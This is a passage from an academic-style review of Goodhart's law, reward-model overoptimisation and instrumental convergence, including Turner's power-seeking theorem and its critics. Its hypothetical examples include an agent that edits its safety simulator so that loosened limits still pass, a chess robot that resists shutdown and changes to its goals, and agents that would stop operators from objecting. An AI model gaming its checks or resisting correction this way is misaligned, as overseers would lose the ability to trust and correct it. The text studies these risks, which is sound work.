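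Armstrong distinguishes two claims that people often conflate. The first is that maximising U raises V by less than maximising V would, which is true by definition unless both raise V equally. The second is that as U increases, V grows more slowly and eventually falls. This second claim needs an argument, because for every V that behaves this way, V′ = 2U − V does the opposite.

| Proxy U | V = U − U²/10 | V′ = 2U − V |
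|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 20 |
| 20 | −20 | 60 |

V′ exceeds U by exactly as much as V falls short of it. Armstrong also gives a less artificial example, in which someone who cares about average welfare might use the welfare of the worst-off person as a proxy. The average can never be lower than the minimum, so this proxy never overestimates average welfare.

In an earlier post, *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong argues that knowing a proxy is imperfect does not by itself give an agent a reason to optimise it less. Suppose the agent thinks every possible error is exactly as likely as its opposite. The errors then cancel out in its calculation of expected value, so its best policy is to maximise the proxy as if there were no error.

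In the discussion under *The reverse Goodhart problem*, one reader objected that V′ is a cheat because its definition contains U. Armstrong answered that the relationship is symmetrical, since V also equals 2U − V′. Another reader tried to repair the law, arguing that a powerful optimiser of U will go far outside the circumstances in which people had observed U and V together. A correlation in those circumstances is not, by itself, a reason to expect one elsewhere, so by default the correlation breaks and V drifts back towards its average.

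The repaired law's prediction depends on the pair of quantities. National income and human flourishing have been correlated in the past, but nothing guarantees that they would still be in an economy redesigned to maximise income. There is reason to expect a link between national income and "twice national income minus flourishing" however far the optimiser goes, because income appears in both. An object's mass and the number of protons and neutrons in it also stay correlated under a great deal of optimisation, because physics links them. That link would fail only if the optimiser made something like a black hole.

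I think this reply correctly explains why the correlation breaks, but a return to the average is bad only for someone who starts above it.

A modest version of Armstrong's point holds. To expect harm from optimising a proxy, we have to know something about the true objective, not just that the proxy is imperfect. If the true objective were the number of oddly shaped clouds over Belgium, which nobody has ever tried to increase, optimising something else would be as likely to raise it as to lower it. Harm to human flourishing is more likely, because people have spent thousands of years arranging the world to suit themselves, and most large changes made for some other purpose would undo part of that work.

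Another reader compared the problem to target shooting. If a rifle's sights are an inch off, a perfect shot lands an inch from the bullseye, which is a small loss. The result is disastrous when someone leaves out a whole dimension, for example by carefully setting the bullet's direction but forgetting to specify where it should stop.

Scarce resources help to explain why an omission can do so much harm. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives the example of a university department that judges its research by the number of papers it publishes. At first the department does more good research. But its members have limited time, and eventually they can publish more only by spending less time making each paper original or significant, so they publish many variations on the same paper.

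## When optimising a proxy is harmless and when it is catastrophic

Counting papers improved research at Neth's university department for a while, then began to hurt it. With many proxies, the true result likewise rises and then falls as optimisation pressure grows. How far it falls depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed and on what the system has to give up to score higher.

### The rise, the peak and the fall

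Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this curve in language models using reward models, which are trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true reward. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning.

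They measured optimisation pressure by the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. It is zero when both give every answer the same probability, and it grows as they drift apart. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for 1,000 samples and 10.0 for 60,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

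R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants fitted to the results. With α = 2 and β = 0.5, for example, the first curve peaks at 2 when d is 2, and by the time d is 4 it has returned to 0, the original model's score. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more data both gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. Developers often add a penalty on KL divergence to keep a model close to the original, but in these experiments the penalty worked no better than stopping the training early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the fall in gold scores also occurs in methods that train directly on preference data,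 without a separate reward model, and that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much pressure a given amount of preference data can support. In their mathematical model, the average gain in true reward over the original policy is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across answers, and p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms in the brackets sets the limit. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation cannot raise the limit and may exploit the proxy's errors.

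Because the limit depends on a logarithm, raising it takes many more comparisons. If p is 1, doubling the limit set by 1,000 comparisons takes about eight trillion. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gold reward grew roughly as the square root of log M, as predicted. For the smallest proxies, though, log M itself fitted about as well.

### Why the true reward turns down

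Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the fall geometrically. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies then fill a shape with flat sides, and each reward function rises fastest in a particular direction.

In an invented example, an office assistant has six hours a day and spends x of them filing and y answering customers. The true reward is x + 2y, but the proxy is 2x + y. The assistant starts idle and always changes its schedule in whatever way raises the proxy fastest.

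| Hours filing | Hours answering customers | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| 6 | 0 | 12 | 6 |

At first the assistant adds two hours of filing for every hour with customers, and both rewards rise. At (4, 2) it runs out of hours. From then on it can raise the proxy only by moving time from customers to filing. Each hour it moves adds 1 to the proxy and subtracts 1 from the true reward.

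If the proxy were closer to the true reward, optimising it might never make the true reward fall. For example, if the true reward were 3x + 2y, it would keep rising after the hours ran out, from 16 to 18. Karwowski and colleagues tested 30,400 combinations of settings in small simulated environments, and the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. In their account, a fall becomes more likely as the angle between the directions of the proxy and true rewards widens and as optimisation pressure increases.

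Designers who know an upper limit on that angle can stop optimising once the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below the sine of that limit times the proxy's steepest possible gain. In the office example the angle is about 37 degrees. If the designers use that as the limit, its sine is 0.6 and the steepest gain is √5, or 2.24, so the cut-off is 1.34. After the hours run out the gain drops to 0.71, so the assistant stops at (4, 2), where the true reward is highest.

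The rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It loses this much because it has to prevent a fall for every true reward within the permitted angle. If the true reward were 3x + 2y and the designers knew only that the angle was at most 37 degrees, they would still stop at (4, 2) and miss the last two points.

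### Light and heavy tails

In the earlier example of a million options, the proxy score U was the true value V plus an independent, normally distributed error X, and more searching always helped. The result can be very different if extreme errors are more common. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call an error heavy-tailed if, for every t > 0,

e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞.

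An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of a very large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. For example, an error that exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for x above 1, is heavy-tailed. A normally distributed error is light-tailed.

The table compares these two kinds of error when V is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The errors have similar standard deviations, 1 for the normal one and 0.87 for the other. Each row gives the average true value of all options that score at least the stated amount.

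| Minimum proxy score | Average true value, normal error | Average true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 0.03 |

With normal errors, true value makes up about half of a high score, as in the earlier example. With heavy-tailed errors, one option in 8,000 has an error above 20, while true values as high as 10 almost never occur. The high-scoring options therefore have ordinary true values and very large errors.

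Kwa and colleagues prove a general result for each case. Both results require V and X to be independent and V to have a finite mean. As the minimum score t rises, the average true value returns to that of an option picked at random if two further conditions hold:

- X is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed. When two independent draws of X have a very large sum, one of them almost always accounts for most of it.
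- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X, so that t^p · P(V > t)/P(X > t) → 0 for some p > 1.

The average true value instead grows without limit if V has no upper bound and the error X satisfies P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) → 0 as t → ∞. Normal errors meet the second condition, but exponential errors do not, even though they are light-tailed, because their ratio is constant.

A satisficer is an agent that accepts any action whose expected score is high enough. Kwa and colleagues note that it could be described as picking at random from everything above a threshold. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a satisficer with a very high threshold does no better than chance.

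A KL penalty doesn't always solve the problem either. If a model gave an answer with a proxy reward of one million once in every 100,000 replies, its average reward would rise by 10 while its behaviour hardly changed. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original model. If the true value is light-tailed, these policies achieve barely more of it than the original does. But if the true value and the proxy's error are independent and both light-tailed, the true value has no upper bound, and the proxy reward has a continuous distribution, then relaxing the penalty towards zero raises the expected true value without limit.

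*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies the correlation between the measure and the true goal among the top scorers, again with independent errors. When both the goal and the error are normal, this correlation shrinks towards zero very slowly but stays positive. The paper also considers a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. In that case, with exponential errors, the correlation reaches zero and further selection neither helps nor harms. With power-law errors, such as the 1/x³ example, the correlation becomes negative, and the average value of the goal falls back to that of a random choice.

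The tail of the true goal matters too. If both the goal and the error follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation between proxy and goal approaches 1 among the top scorers. A venture fund might be in this position if a few companies are worth thousands of times more than the rest and its forecasts are never wrong by that much.

Even a high correlation between a measure and a goal may not make it safe to select only the highest scorers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that when errors are heavy-tailed, a correlation of 0.99 makes it risky to select anything narrower than the top 14%, and that selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

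In all these cases the errors are independent of the true value, and at worst the chosen options end up no better than random ones in the long run. Optimisation can do much more damage when the error depends on the true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which worse options have heavier-tailed errors, although the errors average zero and have the same variance at every true value. As selection becomes stricter, the average true value of the chosen options falls without limit.

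They also simulate a recommender system whose users grow attached to whatever it has shown them, an effect the proxy measure underestimates. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the measure and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8. But the version that scored highest on the measure scored only 986 on the true goal, while the best version scored 56,539.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores from two open reward models were heavy-tailed or light-tailed. The scores looked light-tailed overall, though one set, for random text, was ambiguous. A targeted search for high-scoring text found nothing extreme enough to change that conclusion. But the gold score fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, which independent light-tailed errors can't explain. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the true value, perhaps because the features that inflate a reward model's score also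 make an answer worse.

Optimising a proxy can fail when its error depends on the true value, V, even if every error is light-tailed and averages zero. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, V is normally distributed, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 for options with V between −1 and 1 but is zero for all others. The proxy scores the best options perfectly, but the mediocre options' scores vary so much that, under strict selection, they fill nearly all the top places. As selection gets stricter, the average true value levels off at 1, the top of the mediocre range, although Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0.

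### Missing attributes and bad trade-offs

Such dependence arises easily when a proxy leaves out something that needs time or money. In the model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020), people value several attributes of the world, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and the proxy counts only some. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as showing that, under certain conditions, every proxy that omits an attribute is catastrophic.

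Suppose a restaurant has twelve hours of staff time to divide between cooking, serving and cleaning. The true value is the sum of the logarithms of the hours spent on each, so losing the last few minutes of any activity greatly reduces this value. The proxy leaves out cleaning.

| Cooking | Serving | Cleaning | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
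| 5.95 | 5.95 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| 5.995 | 5.995 | 0.01 | 3.6 | −1.0 |

In the first row six hours are idle, and using them improves both scores. After that, extra time for cooking and serving has to come from cleaning. The last two rows have almost the same proxy score, but the true value is much lower in the final row, and it falls without limit as cleaning approaches zero. If the true value were total hours worked, moving hours away from cleaning would do no harm. The damage therefore depends on how badly people need the attribute missing from the proxy when little of it is left.

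Neth objected that this model covers only proxies that leave something out, whereas a designer might include everything people care about in a simplified form. Cross and colleagues study proxies of this second kind, which increase with every attribute people value but may trade one attribute against another at the wrong rate. In their restaurant example, the proxy rewards both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but it may give so much weight to each extra meal that the agent serves a great many terrible ones.

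Their theorem assumes that the set of possible combinations of attributes is bounded. The frontier of this set consists of the combinations from which no attribute can increase without another decreasing. For any level η below the best achievable value, there is a proxy of this kind whose optimisation leaves the true value at η or lower if and only if some point on the frontier is worth η or less. The outcome can therefore be as bad as the worst point on the frontier, but no worse. If people would be fairly happy anywhere on the frontier, wrong trade-offs can't do much harm. Optimising the proxy can lead to the worst of all possible outcomes only if that outcome is on the frontier, which Cross and colleagues consider possible but not very natural.

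Cross and colleagues also consider designers who test a proxy by comparing it with the true value in sampled situations. If situations vary continuously, some catastrophic proxies pass even a very strict test of this kind. For example, a proxy could match the true value almost everywhere but have a narrow spike of high reward at the worst possible point. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that such a proxy is contrived, and that they have shown only that catastrophic proxies exist. To estimate how likely one is, they would need to know which proxies training tends to produce.

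### How much a safe proxy must contain

Marklund and colleagues make a stronger claim than Cross and colleagues. They give conditions under which virtually any proxy, contrived or not, leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe. Their theorems cover consequentialist objectives, which reward outcomes regardless of how the agent achieves them. With such an objective, a designer can ask for a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one, but the agent is also free to choose a terrible method.

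They give the example of an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits and then edits the simulator so that its code still passes. An incompetent agent could not have made either change. The changes reduce the number of outages but raise the risk of a huge blackout.

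Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The contemporary value, V₀, is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. A robot controlled by a neural network with random weights will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but leaves the world as good as it was. The primordial value, V̄, is the best expected true reward when a very capable agent optimises a reward function chosen without that information. A superintelligent version of the same robot might rearrange the world for an arbitrary purpose. The designer picks a safety threshold V† between the two baselines, and performance below it counts as catastrophic.

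Suppose that an agent which knows its environment maximises the proxy and still reaches V†. Marklund and colleagues prove that the proxy must then carry at least

(1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

bits of information about the true reward. D(a ‖ b) stands for a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)), which is large when b is much closer to zero than a is. The standard deviation σ̄ describes how much the true reward varies when the agent optimises an uninformed reward function. To find p, one takes the best chance a capable agent would have of bringing about each particular outcome, averaged over possible environments, and picks the highest.

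A simple case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and the agent can bring about only one outcome in a thousand, but the designer doesn't know in advance which ones. We can sort the outcomes at random into a thousand groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The agent will choose the outcome in that group that the proxy ranks highest. The designer can be reasonably sure this outcome is safe only if the proxy ranks a safe outcome highest in most of the thousand groups, which requires separate information for each.

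With V† = 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If the most attainable outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance, the proxy needs 2.3 billion bits. That is under 300 megabytes, but all of it must be information about what the designer wants. A person who says which of two answers is better supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 billion comparisons, nearly 8,000 times as many as Aouad and colleagues used. But Marklund and colleagues say that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

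The theorem places no restriction on the proxy's shape, so it also covers a reward that peaks at a set point. Its assumptions about the world are much more restrictive. The most important is that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent and identically distributed. An agent that learned that one blackout is bad would then have learned nothing about another that starts a second later. Human preferences are not like this, and a reward model is useful because it can generalise from the examples it has seen. The theorem also assumes that which outcomes are attainable is unrelated to which are good, and that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment.

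A second version of the theorem partly relaxes the independence assumption. It divides the outcomes into cells so that all outcomes in a cell have the same true reward, and the rewards of different cells are independent. An agent that learns the true reward of one blackout then knows the reward of every blackout in the same cell, but learns nothing about other cells. The formula stays the same except that p becomes the chance of reaching the most attainable cell.

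This could make an enormous difference, because an agent has almost no chance of producing one particular second-by-second history of the grid but might easily produce some history in which the lights stay on. If all such histories formed one cell with a p close to 1, the minimum in the numerical example would drop from 2.3 billion bits to about 2.3. Marklund and colleagues think this generalisation is unlikely to help that much. They consider a world without chance events in which the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable, so a cell is no easier to reach than any single outcome in it. They call this an extreme form of the idea that similar outcomes are about equally attainable. This assumption seems to describe the grid poorly, since an operator can keep the lights on without being able to choose the exact history.

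### Just enough pressure

Since catastrophe in this model comes from competence, Marklund and colleagues also consider an agent with limited capabilities. In the result they call Goldilocks' Law, the agent starts from the best uninformed policies and is penalised for moving away from them, as measured by KL divergence. The parameter λ sets the weight of the proxy reward relative to this penalty. They prove that however few bits the proxy is allowed to carry, some proxy and some λ above zero make the expected true reward exceed V₀, which means the designer does better than with no AI at all.

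The theorem assumes finite numbers of policies and outcomes. It also requires some chance that the best uninformed policies differ in how well they turn out, since otherwise choosing between them would make no difference. The proof uses a proxy equal to a small fraction of the true reward plus independent noise. When λ is barely above zero, the noise is as likely to push the agent towards a bad policy as towards a good one, so its effects cancel and the small fraction of true reward improves the choice on average.

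But the theorem guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists. A designer's actual proxy might have errors that depend on the true reward, and if it mostly favours bad outcomes, even slight optimisation pressure will do harm. The theorem also doesn't give the right value of λ. The stopping rule from Karwowski and colleagues does give a definite stopping point, but designers can use it only if they already know roughly how far their proxy is from the true reward.

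Marklund and colleagues also suggest letting the agent keep learning what people want while it works. Their catastrophe theorems do not cover this case because they apply only to a fixed proxy. The grid's operators could object the first time the agent loosened a safety limit, so nobody would have to foresee that it might.

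## Instrumental convergence

People can correct an agent during its work only if it lets them. If an agent that maintains an electricity grid cared only about its score, and worked out that the operators' objections would lower it, it would have a reason to keep them from objecting. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different goals would have similar reasons.

### The chess robot and Bostrom's list

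Bostrom credits the computer scientist Steve Omohundro with the pioneering work on instrumental convergence. Omohundro's *The basic AI drives* (2008) argued that almost all advanced AI systems would guard their goals, protect themselves and acquire resources. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of Omohundro's lecture on that paper, describes a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so if it can foresee this, it will try to prevent it. It will also try to copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, like a "human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro recalls that very clever adults kept disputing the reasoning, though a nine-year-old nephew followed it easily.

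The robot also has reason to protect its utility function, the rule that gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) describes someone trying to make the robot value checkers as well. The robot resists because it would then play less chess. It does have reason to improve itself, since a better algorithm would help in every later game, but a careless change that altered its goals would do damage for just as long. Omohundro therefore expects such systems to study themselves closely before changing anything.

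All this assumes that the robot is a maximiser. Omohundro argues that self-improving systems will tend to become maximisers, because other kinds of agent waste resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, paying for petrol and never ending up better off. A system that noticed such a flaw would have a reason to remove it. Bostrom is more cautious, because an agent may lose little by keeping its inconsistencies if nobody exploits them. Tarsney assumes maximisers in order to study them, but also doubts that optimisation must produce them.

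Omohundro called these tendencies "drives". Bostrom prefers "instrumental goals", because we wouldn't say that people have a drive to file tax returns, even though filing them helps people get many of the things they want. He lists five such goals and qualifies each one.

| Instrumental goal | Why it helps | When it may not |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists can keep working towards its goal | An exact copy could do the work instead |
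| Keeping its final goals | A future self with other goals would work for something else | Adopting a new goal could make the agent's promises believable |
| Cognitive enhancement | A cleverer agent makes better decisions | Reliable advice may be cheaper |
| Better technology | The agent gets more from the same materials | Developing it may cost more than it returns |
| More resources | Matter, energy and time serve almost any project | They may be too expensive, or rivals may already hold them |

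Bostrom uses the sea squirt as an example of an agent that no longer needs intelligence. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

Bostrom thinks a superintelligent agent without serious rivals would have reason to seek resources without limit. Once it could build self-copying spacecraft, a single launch would eventually bring in the resources of many star systems. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use these resources to defend the planet or to compute how best to use it.

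The concern about instrumental convergence depends largely on another of Bostrom's claims, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any final goal is compatible with almost any degree of intelligence. If every sufficiently intelligent agent came to care about people, its pursuit of resources would be much less alarming.

Three examples recur in this literature. The paperclip maximiser, which Bostrom introduced in 2003, does harm by acquiring resources. The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a machine that has to fetch coffee. It can't do that if it is switched off, so even this modest task gives it a reason to stay on. In an older story, usually credited to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, a machine turns the Earth into computers to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem about prime numbers. In Bostrom's version, an agent calculates the decimals of pi, a task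 that never ends.

### Useful, pursued, and pursued at any cost

In each of these stories the agent has one goal and values nothing else. Thorstad distinguishes three claims. Goal Realization is the claim that things like power would help with many goals, and Goal Pursuit is the claim that many agents would pursue them. The third, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is the hardest to establish. It is the claim that many agents would be likely to pursue these things to a degree that would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity if they succeeded.

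Thorstad uses money to illustrate how much these claims differ. Money helps with many of Thorstad's goals, and Thorstad hopes to be paid every month but would not rob a bank, even with no risk of being caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. Hardly anyone tries to take over the world, and most people would not want to rule it.

Even a completely selfish agent might not pursue something useful, because pursuing it can have drawbacks that having it does not. Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that a billion dollars would help with most people's plans, yet few people try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take up years and probably fail.

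Arguments that AI will cause a catastrophe by seeking power depend on the third claim. Researchers commonly defend it by arguing that developers will deploy AI systems with badly wrong goals, an argument that depends on how training goes wrong. Others have looked for a mathematical proof that would hold for most goals.

### The power-seeking theorem

Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known theorem of this kind in 2021. In a simple example of the idea, an agent must choose between being switched off permanently and entering a library with a workshop next door. If it enters, it can stay where it is or move to the other room every hour. Its hourly reward depends on whether it is off, in the library or in the workshop. We know that the three rewards are 1, 2 and 3, but not which is which.

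| Off | Library | Workshop | Where the best outcome lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | The rooms |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | The rooms |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | The rooms |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | The rooms |

In four of the six rankings, the best outcome is in one of the rooms, so a patient agent stays on. It need not value being on for its own sake. Staying on is the more common choice because it leads to two of the three possible outcomes. With 99 connected rooms, the best outcome would be in one of them in 99% of the rankings.

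The result in the last row depends on the agent's patience, because it has to spend an hour in the library, for a reward of 1, before it can reach the workshop. If it valued the next hour's reward at less than half of this hour's, it would prefer to be off, and the six rankings would split evenly between being off and staying on.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a position s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)].

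R(s) is the reward for being in s, and V\*(s) is the total reward the agent gets from s onwards if it acts optimally. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to a reward that comes one step later. E is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent receives that reward whatever it does next, and the fraction in front converts a total into an average per step.

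In the example, an agent that is off receives the same reward forever, so the power of that position is its average reward, which is 2. From the library, the agent can settle in whichever room is better. The better room is worth 2 in the first two rows and 3 in the other four, so the library's power is 16/6, or about 2.7.

The general result replaces the six rows with every possible reshuffling of rewards among states. Position A has at least as many options as position B if, after some relabelling of states, every possible future from B matches a possible future from A. In that case, whatever we believe about the agent's rewards, at least as many reshufflings of those beliefs give A more power than B as give it less. Turner and colleagues also prove that moving to A is optimal at least as often as moving to B, provided the agent can't reach the regions they lead to by some other action.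 The "at least" allows for ties like the impatient agent's.

These models usually represent shutdown as a state that leads only to itself. Because shutdown offers a single future, the best policy avoids it for most reshufflings of the reward. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents which maximise their average reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". They also conjecture that the best policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. The theorem applies to maximisers, meaning agents that follow the best policy for their reward.

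### Dreamland and the shuffled values

Thorstad does not dispute the mathematics but denies that it supports Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. An agent that already wanted to disempower humanity would have reason to avoid being switched off, but this does not explain why it would want to disempower humanity. In the theorem, power is only the ability to achieve whatever the agent values, and an agent could want that ability to save the whales. Thorstad finds little argument for the step from keeping options open to taking other people's resources.

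In a further objection, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can move freely among these states but can never leave the network. If Dreamland had 98 states and the only other states were the library and workshop, 98% of rankings would put the best outcome in Dreamland. By the same reasoning used to predict that agents would resist shutdown, most agents should then enter Dreamland.

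If that prediction is right, designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. If it is wrong, the likely reason is that a sophisticated agent would see that all the dreams are much alike and value them similarly, an idea for which Thorstad has considerable sympathy. But then the number of states in a branch is a poor guide to what an agent will do, and the original argument about shutdown relied on that number.

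One could defend the thesis without the counting. A machine that has to fetch coffee avoids Dreamland because there is no coffee there, however many dreams Dreamland offers. This explains the machine's behaviour well, but it requires knowing the machine's goal, which the theorem was supposed to make unnecessary.

Thorstad also objects to the shuffling of values. An agent that values being off at 3, the library at 2 and the workshop at 1 will switch itself off. Four of the six ways to assign those numbers would lead it to stay on, but the agent acts on the values it has. The shuffling matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with the other values.

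Thorstad imagines a person who could help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the values would produce a robber, but that doesn't mean this person narrowly escaped becoming one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more possible assignments of values that favour crime, without making a crime more likely. Thorstad argues that, similarly, a superintelligent agent with a reasonable capacity to learn values, trained on reasonable though imperfect data, is unlikely to prefer disempowering humanity to being switched off.

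Tarsney answers this kind of objection by pointing out that designers can't be sure which goals training has produced. If most possible goals would lead an agent to seek power, designers shouldn't be extremely confident before deployment that their agent is an exception. Tarsney does not claim that training will be so unreliable, and the known failures of training don't look like random shuffles. The boat that circled for points in Coast Runners did what its reward encouraged, and anyone who had noticed the loophole could have predicted it. To estimate how likely a power-seeking agent is, we would need to know which mistakes training tends to make, and the theorem doesn't model training.

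### Agents with random desires

Gallow grants that a superintelligent agent, Sia, has desires drawn at random, and asks what Sia would choose. Each possible history of the world gets a random number for how much Sia wants it. The numbers are independent, have the same average, and are equally likely to fall above or below it.

Gallow proves that in a one-off decision between any two actions with different expected consequences, such as seizing a power station or leaving it alone, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. Some goals also give reasons against pursuing the items on Bostrom's list. For example, if Sia wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to improve its own intelligence would delay the delivery.

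When there are more than two options or several decisions in a row, Gallow finds three biases. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. With normally distributed desires, the spread of an action's expected utility is proportional to

√(P₁² + P₂² + …),

where the Ps are the probabilities of its possible outcomes. This is 1 for an action with a certain outcome and 0.5 for one with four equally likely outcomes. Across all the desires Sia might have, the certain action's value therefore varies more, so it is more often the best of three or more options, and also more often the worst. This bias doesn't obviously favour Bostrom's instrumental goals. Making oneself cleverer has unpredictable results, so the bias may even count against it.

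Sia is also more likely to keep its desires than to change them. Suppose it will later choose between prizes a and b, and that changing its desires now would make it choose a. If it keeps them, it can choose whichever prize it currently prefers. Even if Sia also cares about whether its desires change, keeping them allows two possible outcomes, while changing them allows only one. If all six rankings of these three outcomes are equally likely, Sia keeps its desires in four of them, as in the example of the fork with the library. Gallow considers this the most plausible item on Bostrom's list.

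The remaining bias is towards having more choices later. If Sia can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's in a game that lasts many days, it will probably wait, since today's prize is only one of many. This resembles Turner and colleagues' result, but Gallow shows that it is not a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Playing can lead to more choices later, so an agent that settles on a complete plan at the start is much more likely to play than to take the safe option.

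None of these biases makes any particular action likely. People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but few will say either. Gallow concludes that the thesis contains "some grains of truth" but is mostly false.

How damaging this is depends on whether random desires are a good model of unknown goals. Under Gallow's assumptions, learning that Sia wants 100 paperclips made on Monday is no evidence about whether it wants 100 made on Tuesday. Most goals that people would give an agent are not like that. An agent that wants paperclips usually wants them however they are made, so a machine that makes more of them serves its goal on either day. Marklund and colleagues' information theorem had a similar weakness, since it assumed that learning about one blackout gives an agent no information about another. Still, Gallow is answering people who say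 that we can predict what a superintelligent agent will do while knowing nothing about its goals. Anyone who replies that its goals will probably resemble ordinary tasks is no longer assuming that we know nothing about them, and needs evidence about real AI systems, which Gallow recommends gathering.

### How much more is useful

Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with a particular alternative. Promoting a goal is naturally understood as making success more likely, but this requires a baseline for comparison. Sharadin considers several fixed baselines, such as doing nothing, and finds that each gives the wrong answer in some cases. For example, if an applicant will get a job by doing nothing and lose it by doing anything else, doing nothing clearly promotes getting the job, even though it can't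 make success more likely when the baseline is also doing nothing.

The argument for dangerous agents has two versions, depending on the alternative to acquiring extreme resources. In the first, extreme resources are better than none for almost any goal. This is plausible but not very worrying, because an agent will rarely face only those two options. In the second, extreme resources are better than moderate ones for almost any goal. This would be more worrying if true, but Sharadin says it is false. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to stay middle-class is better off without the million.

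A claim about what an agent has reason to do can mislead if it leaves out the alternative. In Sharadin's example, a man called Brett has reason to cook and eat people, whatever his goals. This sounds alarming if the reader isn't told that his only alternative is to cook and eat poison.

Calculating pi looks like a counterexample, since an agent could always use another computer to compute more digits. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most goals are open-ended in this way. Even for goals that are, having extreme resources may help even if trying to get them doesn't, because getting them is difficult and the attempt can fail disastrously. Sharadin, for example, would happily own many millions of dollars but would rather not pursue them.

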